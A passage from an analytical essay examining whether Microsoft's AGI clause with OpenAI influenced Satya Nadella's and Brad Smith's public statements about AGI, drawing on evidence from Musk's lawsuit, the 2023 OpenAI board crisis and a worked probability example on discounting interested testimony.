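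The end of the clause also gave Nadella a reason to promote AGI. Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 whatever happened, and a large stake in the company. He told Stratechery that Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology to improve its own models, and that "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well". Yet he told companies that they might not need the most capable models, and later that nobody knew how to align them. If he had been following Microsoft's financial interest alone, he would have spent the summer telling investors that AGI was near.

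His view of growth hardly changed. In December 2026 he still treated economic growth as what intelligence should produce, seven months after the clause could last have given him a reason to. He had also called himself "AGI-pilled" only about the economy, so what he said changed less than the dates in the table suggest.

### Smith and the choice of OpenAI's board

When Smith made his forecast, the public did not know how closely he had been involved in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The day after OpenAI dismissed Altman, Smith told Nadella that Microsoft was ready to set up a new subsidiary to support Altman, according to GeekWire. On 21 November, Smith texted with Nadella and Altman about who should sit on OpenAI's new board. He called one candidate "Solid, thoughtful, calm" and thought it "too risky" to let the economist Larry Summers decide Altman's future, but Summers still joined the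 board.

This board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Nine days later, Smith told reporters there was no chance of AGI within a year. He was an interested party, and Musk was right to complain that Microsoft had helped choose the board's members.

But the messages GeekWire quotes don't mention AGI. Smith said he worried about what Summers might do to Altman. Microsoft also had little to fear from the clause over the following 12 months, since OpenAI was far from being able to earn $100 billion.

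A wish to reassure people fits Smith's words better, since reporters were asking him about the alarming Q* story on the day he was announcing new data centres. He was just as calm about existential risk that month, and the clause can't explain that remark because the published terms attached no penalty to a catastrophe. A wish to reassure people can explain it, and so can sincere belief.

Nadella's testimony in May 2026 also suggests that Smith was offering reassurance rather than speaking from knowledge when he denied that Q* led to Altman's dismissal. According to The Next Web, Nadella testified that nobody ever gave him a clear explanation of why the board removed Altman. Smith may have known more than his boss, but it is more likely that neither knew.

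Nadella was also reassuring customers. During the crisis he said that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared, a remark quoted in Musk's *Complaint*. He explained, "I don't want any customer of ours to be worried about it".

### What the court documents show

Musk's lawsuit produced the best evidence of what Microsoft's leaders thought in private. Some of it supports the view that people at Microsoft were sceptical long before they had a contract to protect. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, wrote in an email thread around January 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) likewise describes executives who doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. Shum's email is useful evidence because he was writing to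 colleagues before there was an AGI clause to consider. But it is little evidence of the views of Nadella, who had written about a "new species" only the year before.

In early 2023, Microsoft's planners targeted a $92 billion return on its investments in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Landymore gives roughly the same figure for the profits that would count as "sufficient AGI" under that year's contract. The match strongly suggests that the two companies based the contract's definition of AGI on what Microsoft hoped to earn, but it isn't good evidence that the contract then shaped Nadella's opinions.

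Some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to the Journal's sources. They accepted it in 2019 because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Nadella may have shared that view and called AGI declarations nonsense because he thought the idea was confused. He also had a financial reason to say so, because he knew a declaration could be expensive for Microsoft.

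The 2025 negotiations show how easily a professional judgement can follow a client's interest. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, put it at $353 billion, according to GeekWire. A lower value would presumably have entitled Microsoft to a larger share. Neither bank was necessarily dishonest, because a valuation, like a forecast of AGI, depends on many uncertain assumptions.

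The published accounts of the evidence don't include any message in which Nadella or Smith decides to talk AGI down because of the clause. Musk's lawyers would probably have liked to find one, as they chose their exhibits to support his case. But the lack of such a message is limited evidence, because they were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, not that Nadella had slanted an interview. Smith is also a lawyer, and American courts usually let a company withhold confidential legal advice, so a conversation about what to say in public might never have reached the court. It's also possible that nobody wrote it down.

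The testimony adds little. According to California Insider, one of Musk's lawyers told reporters that Nadella had confirmed a duty to maximise profit for Microsoft. Most chief executives of listed companies could say something similar, so this doesn't show which of his remarks were meant to serve that duty. Quartz reported that Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI. By April 2026, Microsoft's whole AI business was bringing in about that much every three months, so selling AI was probably a stronger motive than protecting those payments. The two motives overlap, though, because much of what Microsoft sold ran on OpenAI's models.

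### How much the clause can explain

The clause probably explains some of Nadella's wording in 2025, especially his attack on "self-claiming", and it may have made him more scornful about AGI. It explains very little about his growth test, which served no purpose in the contract and continued after the clause ended. Even without the clause, he had reason to believe AGI wasn't close, because the best models were still so limited in early 2025.

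Sincere belief and a wish to reassure people explain almost all of Smith's statements better than the clause does. He may have been glad that his forecast suited the contract, but there is no evidence that he made it for that reason. He also began proposing safety brakes and licences while the clause was in force and continued after it ended.

A financial interest makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to be near or far. An independent expert would say "not close" 90% of the time if AGI is far and 20% of the time if it is near. Hearing this from the expert should raise the probability that AGI is far away to 82%, from 50%. An executive whose company has a contract with an AGI clause might say the same thing 95% of the time if AGI is far and 70% of the time if it is near. Hearing it from him should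 raise the probability only to 58%.

What Altman and Musk said should be discounted for the same reason, since Altman's company could have gained from an early declaration and Musk's lawsuit depended on GPT-4 being AGI. Claims that anyone can check don't need this discount. Smith's 12-month forecast came true whatever his motives were, and Nadella was right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own AGI announcement, even though Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI.
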